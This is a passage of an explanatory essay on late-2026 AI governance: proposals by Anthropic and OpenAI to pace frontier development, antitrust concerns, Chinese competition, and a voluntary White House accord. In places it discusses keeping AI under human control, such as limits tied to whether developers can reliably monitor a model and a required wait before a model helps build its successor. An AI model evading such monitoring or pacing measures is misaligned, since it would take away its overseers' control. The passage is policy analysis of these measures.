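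The claim may fail, since three executives publicly agreeing with a rival's essay falls short of a binding deal. But the companies do face a legal risk. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) cites the law firm Vinson & Elkins, which considers joint safety testing lawful but warns that a pact to slow innovation comes close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Two former American competition officials agree that companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption covering safety talks, but the companies had not received one by 19 November.

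Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and let the government block training or release. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the first based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. The two-player game describes the same disadvantage.

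David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can bear the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones. This objection has some force against audits and paperwork, but less against a mandatory wait before a frontier model helps to build its successor, because few small firms would trigger that wait.

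Another objection is that China would overtake an America that slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the lead might shrink by less than the length of the delay. A rival that depends on the leader's work therefore gains less from the leader's restraint than it would in the two-player game, and a country gives up less by holding back alone.

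Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

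The main joint arrangement is the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may train its next model.
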